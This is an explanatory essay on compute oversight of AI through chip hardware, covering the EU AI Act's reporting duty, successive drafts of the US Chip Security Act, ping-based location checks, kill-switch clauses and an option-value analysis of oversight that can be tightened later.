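# Compute oversight that can be tightened in an emergency: insurance or slippery slope?

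## AI chips, light oversight and the two views of it

Compute oversight is the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, usually measured in arithmetic operations. The largest models need so much of it that a government can learn a good deal about who is building them from who owns the chips, where the chips are and who rents time on them. Many of the measures that governments have adopted or considered are light. They cover few companies, collect little information and give officials no means of stopping a computation. Under some proposals, the system would be designed so that officials could tighten it quickly if AI became dangerous. Supporters see this ability as insurance, while civil-liberties critics fear that officials might use it to expand oversight without good cause.

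### Why chips are easier to watch than software

An AI model is built from data, algorithms (the procedures by which the model learns from the data) and compute. The compute comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and researchers began using for AI training in the early 2010s. Developers now link thousands of them in a single data centre. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

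Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is also the easiest of the three ingredients to govern. It is detectable because a large training run, the long computation that produces a model, occupies thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment, which a company can hardly assemble unnoticed. It is also excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using it. A chip sits in one place, does a finite amount of work and stops when its holder unplugs it, whereas a file on the internet is almost free to share. Sastry and colleagues contrast compute with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

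Compute is also quantifiable. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the paper appeared, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that. A run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros, the size at which the US government once required developers to report) would then take about 94 million chip-hours, or eleven weeks on 50,000 chips. Someone who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, can reverse this calculation to estimate the size of the run without seeing the developer's code.

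Few firms make the chips, too. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs that year. A rule that binds a few companies can therefore cover almost every new chip before it reaches a customer.

Skilled people matter to AI too, but Sastry and colleagues observe that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit how far a state may govern researchers. Monitoring chips is appealing partly because it seems to leave people alone, though the critics doubt that it does.

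Compute oversight may also become less appealing over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, and some specialised models have never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving models. This is a good answer for risks that appear first in the most capable models, but a weaker one for dangers tied to a fixed level of ability. To keep catching models that reach that level, an overseer has to lower the compute threshold over time, and each reduction brings more people under oversight.

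### Five dimensions of oversight

Oversight is light when it covers few actors, requires little reporting from them and cannot itself stop a computation. Tightening is any later change that covers more actors, requires more information or more frequent reports, uses the information for new purposes or adds power to restrict computation.

Three kinds of measure recur in the debate. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report very large training runs, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the terms. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, describes a version in which companies hold the data and alert the authorities only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Several proposals would have cloud providers, which rent out computing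 power, check their customers' identities much as banks do. The table uses the narrow form of this check that Heim and colleagues recommend.

| | Reporting of large training runs (EU) | Location checks on exported chips (US bill) | Identity checks by cloud providers (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Companies with advanced US chips abroad | Direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute |
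| What | That a model has reached the threshold; technical documents on request | Whether a chip is still where it should be, to within about 50 miles | The buyer's identity, with chip-hours, chip types and how the chips connect |
| How often | Once per model, within two weeks | Depends on the method, from periodic audits to signals from the chip | At purchase |
| Purpose | To assess and reduce large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society | To catch smuggling | To notice worrying or sudden advances in AI |
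| Power to order | Corrections, or limits on the model's sale in the EU | None over the chip itself | None in the check itself |

A measure can be light in one respect and heavy, or easily made heavier, in another. The EU column is light except for its last row, the European Commission's power under *Article 93* to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to the market rather than the data centre, so it does not halt a computation, but it goes well beyond a duty to report. The Commission can also extend the first row to more models without new legislation, because the Act lets it adjust the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

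The purpose of identity checks matters too. Heim and colleagues want them for the sake of AI safety. The US Commerce Department proposed its own in January 2024. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that these applied to foreign customers and grew partly out of an earlier order against malicious cyber activity. A cloud company would keep much the same record in both cases, but the two proposals differ in who may use it and for what.

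In late 2026 the EU reporting duty is in force. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The United States has focused more on restriction than on reporting. President Trump revoked the order behind the federal reporting rule. The Chip Security Act is still a bill, one of three that senators are considering for the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the 2024 identity rule as proposed and not enacted.

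Washington does have export controls. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes how, as recently as June 2026, these covered the sale of advanced chips but left foreign customers free to rent the same chips through the cloud. The bill in that story would only have let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop restricted users from renting overseas the chips they may not buy. It is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before it has dealt with public comments. Because it restricts who may use a chip, it goes beyond light oversight.

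### How a chip can report on itself

Regulators can enforce all these duties through paperwork and inspections. The most disputed proposals would have the chip supply some of the evidence, using a few standard tools.

Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip, and the manufacturer can often replace it with an update. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file; changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. In attestation, the chip calculates a hash of its own firmware, signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends the result. The recipient compares that hash with the hash of the approved version to learn which software controls the chip, without learning what its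 user is computing.

A location check can use the same signature. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

Signatures also protect a chip from false updates if it is built to refuse any firmware without a valid signature from a named key holder. Manufacturers need this to repair security flaws safely. But a new rule can be delivered the same way as a repair, and the signature check confirms only that the right people signed it, not that the rule is wise. Anyone who installs a modest check on an updatable chip today therefore also installs a means of delivering a stricter one later. The two sides disagree about what follows from this.

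### The insurance view

Supporters of adjustable oversight start from the premise that nobody knows how hard it will be to keep advanced AI safe. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the flexHEG, a tamper-protected processor that would check or enforce updatable rules on an AI chip. They acknowledge that the risks they discuss are all speculative to some degree, and see this as a reason to build something adjustable, so that the rules can change with the evidence. In one version, each chip would have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working, and the authorities could shorten or lengthen that interval as the situation required.

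If AI turns out to be manageable, the system stays at its light setting, and society has spent some engineering effort and put up with a little reporting. If AI turns out to be dangerous, officials can respond within one update cycle. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still accept this reasoning, just as a homeowner who does not expect a fire can sensibly insure against one.

The case is stronger because hardware is slow to change. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million just to bring such technology to the point where industry could take it over. It also predicts that the data centres of the next few years will hold most of the AI hardware of the future. If so, a government that waits for clear proof of danger will find them already full of chips it cannot adjust. It also cannot always rely on punishing offenders afterwards.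 Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on compute for harms that justify acting in advance, and the shorter essay by their co-authors gives the example of a harm too large for anyone to compensate.

Supporters also make a civil-liberties argument. IFP argues that policymakers without good verification tools must choose between leaving misuse unchecked and prying into everyone's work. Attestation would let a developer prove one fact, such as that a model passed a safety test, and keep the rest private. The essay compares this to the odometer, which let honest sellers of used cars prove how far a car had travelled. An odometer also measures distance without recording the route. A government that lacks precise tools in an emergency may well use crude ones, such as seizing chips or closing data centres.

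The argument for light oversight is weakest where it calls the oversight "cheap", because that counts only the cost of the chips and the forms. Critics begin by objecting that this leaves out how a standing power to tighten oversight might change the relationship between a government and the people who depend on computers.

### The critics' view

A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose adjustable oversight because of who might hold the controls later. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra warns of function creep, in which a system comes to be used for purposes other than those people accepted it for. Vipra's example is facial recognition, which police forces can introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Vipra argues that effective controls on chips would let governments watch and shut down any computing they consider "inconvenient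 or dangerous". The worry is that governments would use this power against computing that is merely inconvenient to them. One example cannot establish how often function creep occurs, but it shows that a sympathetic first purpose does not prevent it.

Vipra also argues that controls on exported chips give China and other countries a strong reason to build their own, so the controls may fail at their original task while the new powers over everyone else remain. This weakens the insurance argument, because the controls would then be no help in an emergency. Vipra therefore wants policymakers and civil society to resist such controls before anyone installs them.

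Chipmakers, who have a commercial interest, also object. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a built-in off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for itself, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also points out that its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, television broadcasting and casino machines. Because AI chips are general-purpose, a mechanism that can stop a dangerous computation on them can also stop many harmless ones.

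Supporters have a fair reply to some of this. The Center for AI Safety points out that the location checks in the Chip Security Act contain no off-switch, and Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They calculate that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at 2024 prices, which leaves out every private individual and university laboratory. But these are the present limits, and critics object to how easily they could be changed.

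The slippery-slope view rests on an idea about what restrains governments. The law forbids some intrusions, while others never happen because they would be slow, costly or technically impossible. These practical barriers protect people even when a government ignores or rewrites the law, but a system that officials can tighten within weeks removes them. The public agrees once, when the system is light and its managers seem trustworthy. The expansions come later, one at a time, perhaps under people the designers would never have chosen. Several leading supporters of compute oversight take this argument seriously. Heim and colleagues call the governance of compute a "double-edged sword" that could entrench authoritarian regimes, and grant that "some things are better ungoverned".

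Both sides are describing the ability to tighten oversight quickly and inexpensively, which makes the system useful as insurance but also worth capturing. One compromise is a legal or technical cap on how far oversight can be tightened. But a cap that stops an abusive government would also stop a responsible one in the emergency for which supporters wanted the system. It is unclear whether anyone can limit the ability to tighten oversight without making it useless.

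## How a light system is tightened: the Chip Security Act

Officials can tighten compute oversight by changing the law, the software on the chips or the chips themselves. Each change needs the agreement of different people and takes a different length of time, which affects how useful it would be in an emergency and how easily a government could abuse it.

### Law, software and hardware

The quickest change is usually a legal rule about data that someone already collects. Suppose a government keeps a register of exported chips to catch smugglers. If a new rule let a second agency use the register to estimate how much compute each foreign company owned, oversight would gain a new purpose without any change to the chips. The agency in charge can make such a rule alone if an existing statute is broad enough; otherwise the legislature has to vote. The chips' owners don't have to agree. An ordinary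 rule, which requires the agency to take public comments first, can easily take a year, but an agency can avoid that wait by issuing an interim final rule, as the Commerce Department did in November 2026. A legal rule cannot, however, produce information that neither the chip nor its owner records.

Getting new information out of chips already in use requires changing their software. For firmware, the manufacturer has to write, test and sign the update, and the owner has to install it. The owner can refuse unless a law or contract requires the update or the chip stops working without it. Ordinary chips have no deadline like the flexHEG's three-month update cycle, so how long an update takes to reach them depends on how much pressure the manufacturer or the government can put on the owners.

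Nvidia recently showed how a company can apply that pressure. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that would let customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, the company said that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use the tool to prove where their GPUs are. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. No legislature voted on the requirement, although Congress was considering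 a tracking law and Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify about smuggling three days after the announcement.

New hardware takes the longest to introduce. Even after a development programme such as IFP's three-year one, a designer has to add the feature to a chip, a factory has to make the chip and customers have to buy it, while older chips stay in use. But once chips contain a processor that can halt a computation, a signed update is enough to change which computations it halts.

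### A bill in two stages

The Chip Security Act combines a light measure with a procedure for expanding it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, with the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the Act. The Act is meant to catch people who smuggle advanced American chips to countries that may not buy them, above all China.

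In the first stage, the Secretary of Commerce would require some way of checking where exported chips have gone. In the second, the Secretary would study stronger measures and could then require them. Congress would receive a report on the study but would not have to vote again. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the early version of this second stage covered protection against tampering and "functionality throttling", which means slowing a chip down.

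Foster originally wanted stronger rules. Shortly before the bill was introduced, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described a plan for rules to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a valid export licence. The bill as introduced required only the tracking, and called for the power to interfere with a chip to be studied.

### How a ping locates a chip

Commerce could satisfy the first stage without any new technology, for example by sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre. The most technical option is a ping, in which a server times a chip's signed reply. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) summarises Foster's version, which relies on "cryptographic challenges". A check of this kind has four steps:

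1. A "landmark" server in a known place picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the right chip signed the right number.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A smuggler cannot replay an old reply because the number is new each time, and cannot have another machine answer in the chip's place because the reply requires the chip's own key.

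The last step is to calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip, which is the signal's speed multiplied by half the delay, because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server by fibre. An overseer who fears that a smuggler has a faster link, such as radio, should use the speed of light in empty space, which gives 1,500 km.

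The chip is usually much closer than this, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, 6 would remain for the round trip and the maximum distance by fibre would fall to 600 km. The server can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if the chip is known to need at least that long to sign. It can also send many pings and use the quickest reply, since congestion adds delay but no reply can arrive sooner than the travel time allows.

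This means a smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow reply proves very little, because the chip could be in China or nearby on a bad connection.

A rough distance is often enough to show which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants to know which country each exported chip goes to, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a server in Singapore that received a reply within 10 milliseconds could rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland even at the higher speed. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond, which leaves hardly any time for signing.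 Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A round trip over that distance by fibre takes only a third of a millisecond.

The ping reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, and some designs would send no data out at all. But the method works only if the key stays inside the chip. If a smuggler left a decoy computer near the server without the key, it would have to forward each number to the real chip, and the delay would show that the chip was far away. A smuggler who extracted the key could have the decoy sign the replies itself and use the real chip anywhere. A serious attempt to defeat the light check would therefore give officials a reason to demand better protection against tampering, one of the subjects of the bill's second stage.

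### How the text changed

The bill began as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). A marked-up revision, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), followed in July, and a clean draft with much the same content, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), in August. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a new version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

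| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Location verification on exported chips within 180 days | Location verification within one year, by inspection, company certification, ping or another method | A check for illegal diversion to a "destination of concern" within one year, with a similar choice of methods |
| Reports to government | When a licence holder has credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | The same | If the Secretary chooses: whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray |
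| Methods to study for the second stage | Protection against tampering; workload verification; changing the function of illicitly acquired chips; any other method against unauthorised use | Protection against tampering; any other method against unauthorised use | Protection against tampering; any other method against unauthorised use |
| Purposes of the second stage | Include any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considers appropriate | The same | Export-control compliance, finding diverted chips and smugglers, US technology leadership, smooth implementation |
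| Adopting the results | The Secretary "shall" require suitable methods within two years of the study | "Shall" | "May" |
| Who must supply data for a register of chips | Holders of export licences | The same | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips |
| Kill switches | No clause | No direction to require them | No direction to require them |

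The largest change was to what officials would study for the second stage. The May bill included workload verification and changing a chip's function, but the drafters had removed both by August 2025. Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a chip is running, such as training a large model. Changing a chip's function could mean slowing it down or disabling it. These methods would have moved the system from locating chips to checking what their owners do with them, and then to interfering.

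But they kept the last item on the list, so the June amendment still requires the Secretary to examine "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation of the chips. A future Secretary could argue that workload verification is such a method. The narrower list of purposes makes this harder to argue than it was in 2025, but one of those purposes is compliance with export-control law, which can expand, as it did with the November rule on rented chips. A chip's location doesn't show who is renting it, so an official who wanted to enforce that rule would have a reason to consider other methods.

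The change from "shall" to "may" matters less than it appears to. Both versions leave the Secretary to judge whether a stronger method is appropriate. The May bill required the Secretary to impose a method judged appropriate, while the June wording makes that optional.

The bill's requirements became stricter in two ways. The 2025 text would have required a licence holder to report a chip after learning credible information about it. The June amendment would let the Secretary require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted location, once its holder has had reasonable time to fix the fault. A slow ping, which is not evidence of smuggling, could therefore lead to an innocent data centre being reported to the government. The duty to supply data also expanded from licence holders to almost everyone who handles the chips.

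That duty supports a register. Every version lets Commerce record the location and current user of each covered chip abroad. Commerce could instead leave the data with the companies, as in the version the Center for AI Safety describes, but no draft requires it to. The person who prepared the August draft apparently also had doubts about the register, and asked in brackets what record the government had to keep.

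### Who decides, and how fast

Under the June amendment, tightening is mainly up to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the public and the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and report to three congressional committees. None of them has a veto, though Congress could pass another law. The amendment also applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual federal rules on public comment and judicial review. The amendment's own consultation requirements partly replace those rules.

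The timetable is slow for a measure that supporters might want to use as insurance. If the amendment became law in December 2026, location checks would be due by December 2027 and the first study of stronger methods by December 2028. The Secretary would then have up to two years to impose requirements based on that study, which could push the second stage to the end of 2030. Further studies would follow each year until 2031, so the last new requirements could come as late as 2033. The amendment sets no end date for the requirements themselves.

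Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that some of these periods are longer than Rehman expects AI to take to transform the world. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but correctly notes that the periods are upper limits, so a determined Secretary could move sooner. Even on a faster timetable, the stronger requirements would apply only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip that stayed with the same owner in the same foreign data centre would escape them, and by 2030 there could be a great many such chips.

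The Secretary could also loosen the system by using a waiver clause to suspend any requirement that burdens American competitiveness too much and conflicts with national security, but only if other export controls have failed to deal with rival foreign chips. The Secretary would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. The bill doesn't require such a detailed case for tightening oversight.

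### The clause on kill switches

A kill switch can disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip work only inside a permitted area. The bill's drafts have included a clause on both since July 2025. In the June amendment, the clause begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or function.

Because "direct" means "order", the clause prevents anyone from claiming that Congress ordered the Secretary to require kill switches, or from suing the Secretary for not requiring them. It does not forbid the Secretary to require them. A ban would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require".

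Whether the Secretary could require a kill switch then depends on powers elsewhere in the text. There is a fairly direct argument that the Secretary could. The second stage permits the Secretary to impose enhanced mechanisms, and the study behind it covers any method of preventing unauthorised use, which would include a switch that disables a stolen chip. Another clause preserves the government's other export-control powers, so a Secretary could also try to make a kill switch a condition of an export licence.

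A company that challenged such an order would have good arguments too. The amendment defines its mechanisms mostly as ways of showing that a chip has not gone to the wrong country, and its purposes concern detection rather than disablement. The drafters also deleted the one item that plainly covered changes to a chip's function, which suggests they did not want it. A court might well agree with the company, but people who fear an unscrupulous government would want a firmer safeguard than a possible win in court.

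The same "nothing may be construed to direct" formula introduces two exemptions, for chips inside the United States and for chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Other provisions back up both exemptions, but none backs up the assurance about kill switches. The power to require checks covers only chips that are exported or transferred abroad, so the Secretary would need another law to require checks on chips in a Texas data centre. The definitions also exclude chips not intended for data centres, such as a gamer's graphics card, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches.

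The list of places where chips may not go is easier to extend, because a "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary". The exemption for American chips also limits the Act as insurance, since none of the Act's powers would apply if a dangerous AI system appeared in an American data centre.

### Can it work, and is it safe?

The chip industry has mainly objected that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety describes a letter in which trade associations asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The center answers that nobody can test a system worldwide while opposing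 its deployment, and that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips.

In an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, recounted by Newsroom America, Foster replied that Nvidia's own representatives had been asked in technical discussions whether they could carry out the bill's measures and had answered, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. One legislator's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own, but later that month Nvidia told its foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location partly from signal delays. It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

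A check can be feasible and still fail to stop a determined smuggler. Nvidia cautiously describes its requirement as a way "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", in a statement quoted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). An honest cloud company will install the software and leave it alone, but the checks may not work against someone who tampers with the software or disconnects the chips from the internet. A disconnected chip would at least fail to confirm its location, and an inspector could then look for it.

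Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be a surprise. If the owner of a data centre knows when inspectors will arrive, it may be able to bring the missing chips back for the day. Rehman's complaint is that the first stage is too light to do its job, which shows that pressure to tighten a system can come from people who want it to serve its original purpose.

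The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticises the 2025 bill, including its plan to study workload checks and changes to a chip's function, which on the paper's reading include a kill switch. Any mechanism that lets an outsider reach a chip is also a target for attackers, and the danger depends on what the mechanism can do. If a chip only signs a random number, an attacker who abuses this feature learns roughly where the chip is. If the chip accepts remote orders to slow down or stop, an attacker who steals the right key could disable data centres.

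The sponsors have partly answered this objection. They removed both methods from the list, and the June amendment directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing the second stage. But they also weakened one assurance. The August 2025 draft did not require the Secretary to impose anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and by June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermined". The security objection has little force against a well-built ping, but it would apply in full if a Secretary used the phrase "any other method" to bring back the methods the drafters removed.

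Companies also fear for their foreign sales. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objects to workload verification in particular and warns that the bill will add to allies' existing distrust of American products, which ITI calls unfounded. The first stage checks only location, but that does little to reassure a foreign buyer if an American official can later demand more, so the buyer would see the ability to tighten as a defect in the product. Chinese officials had already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shutdown features in 2025. The bill's sponsors expect instead that chips with reliable location checks would let the United States relax its export rules and sell to more countries, and each version asks the Secretary to recommend ways of doing so.

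### The Act in the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Act in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That version required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June amendment instead required them to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which gives the department more room to require less.

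Supporters of the Chip Security Act then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move in July to include it with two other measures aimed at China, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

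On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico considered this a significant step. According to Faisal, leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, Scott's was the last approval needed, and Bloomberg expected the text of the package within days. In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act is therefore close to passing but is not yet law. Faisal writes that Commerce would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the flexible June amendment better than the original bill. The negotiators can still change the clauses on kill switches and "any other method", and changing one verb in either could alter what a future Secretary may do.

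Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to propose another bill in the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This resembles the part of Foster's 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

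## What the ability to tighten later is worth

A licence system like the one Foster plans would give officials a power over chips that they might never need. Economists value such a power by its option value, which is the gain from being able to decide later, with better information, compared with making the best decision now.

### Where the idea comes from

Option value began as an argument about whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its future costs and benefits are uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered this question. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods and assumes that the uncertainty ends when the second begins.

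Suppose that developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, while wild land will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 8 on average, so someone who had to commit now would build and get 10. Someone who waited could keep the land wild if it turned out to be worth 16 and build if it turned out to be worth 0. The average of 16 and 10 is 13, so the option value is 3. But if a building put up now would earn more than 3 during the first period, it would be better not to wait.

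Fisher proves that option value is never negative, because someone who waits can still do what they would have done at the start. This holds even for people who don't dislike risk. Fisher also shows that the result is mathematically the same as one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in 1994 for a company deciding when to build a factory. In both cases, waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. The OECD likewise names uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn as the three conditions for option value.

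Several authors apply this reasoning to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. MIRI is a research organisation that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but the paper argues that people who disagree about the danger could still agree to build the switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size.

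*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, makes the argument most explicitly. Governments may one day want to restrain AI, and keeping that option open would require fairly little of them today. Barnett rates how hard it would be to recover from each way of losing the option. A government can still reverse companies' excessive political influence. Recovering chips that have scattered to unknown owners would be difficult, and undoing the invention of a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

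### Building the system may be hard to reverse too

An oversight system may be hard to remove once a government installs it, which is a reason to wait. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) examines the same tradeoff in pollution policy, where permanent damage is a reason to act early and unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait. In its example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, so adopting it immediately would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government would regret the expense if the harm turned out to be half as serious as expected, which it may. Waiting ten years to find out is worth $87 million more than acting now.

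Pindyck then changes the assumptions. If 1 per cent of the pollution disappears each year instead of 2 per cent, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. If the government can get back 90 per cent of the cost by cancelling the policy after ten years, acting now is also better, by $98 million. If it can get back less than 62.5 per cent, the right to cancel is worth nothing, because a government that has already paid would do better to keep the policy.

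The slippery-slope argument amounts to a claim that little of the cost of compute oversight is recoverable. Chips with a control processor would stay in data centres for years after a government lost interest in them, and an agency that has a register can keep a copy. The economist Sims notes that, in models of pollution policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. An AI catastrophe could be more permanent than most pollution, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that "keeping options open" is not enough to justify oversight. Installing the system could also end the public's option to keep its computing free of remote control.

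This favours steps that a later government can undo. A research programme like the one IFP proposes would shorten the time needed to build a system without giving anyone a new power. Reporting duties, a light form of oversight, can supply some of the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the government decided. With AI this is only partly true, since officials who receive no reports may learn about a large training run late or never.

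### A simple model

A rough model shows what the value depends on. Let p be the chance of an AI emergency, L the loss it would cause and s the share of that loss that timely tightening would avert. The warning time, w, runs from the first sign on which officials would act to the last moment at which acting would help. A government with a prepared system needs a time t1 to act, and one without a system needs a longer time, t2. The expected gain from preparing is:

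p × s × L × [P(w ≥ t1) − P(w ≥ t2)] − cost

P(w ≥ t1) is the chance that the warning is long enough for a prepared government to act in time, and P(w ≥ t2) is the chance that it is long enough for an unprepared one. The difference is the chance that the warning time falls between t1 and t2. If the warning is shorter than t1, even a prepared government is too late, and if it is longer than t2, a government could wait for the alarm before building the system.

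If p is 5 per cent, s is 0.4 and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the gain before costs is 0.05 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1.2 per cent of L. These numbers are illustrative, as is the $10 trillion loss in the table. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain before costs, as a share of L | Gain if L is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | $120 billion |
| Chance of an emergency is 1%, not 5% | 0.24% | $24 billion |
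| Chance of an emergency is 10%, not 5% | 2.4% | $240 billion |
| Tightening averts 0.1 of the loss, not 0.4 | 0.3% | $30 billion |
| Prepared government is in time with probability 0.4, not 0.8 | 0.4% | $40 billion |
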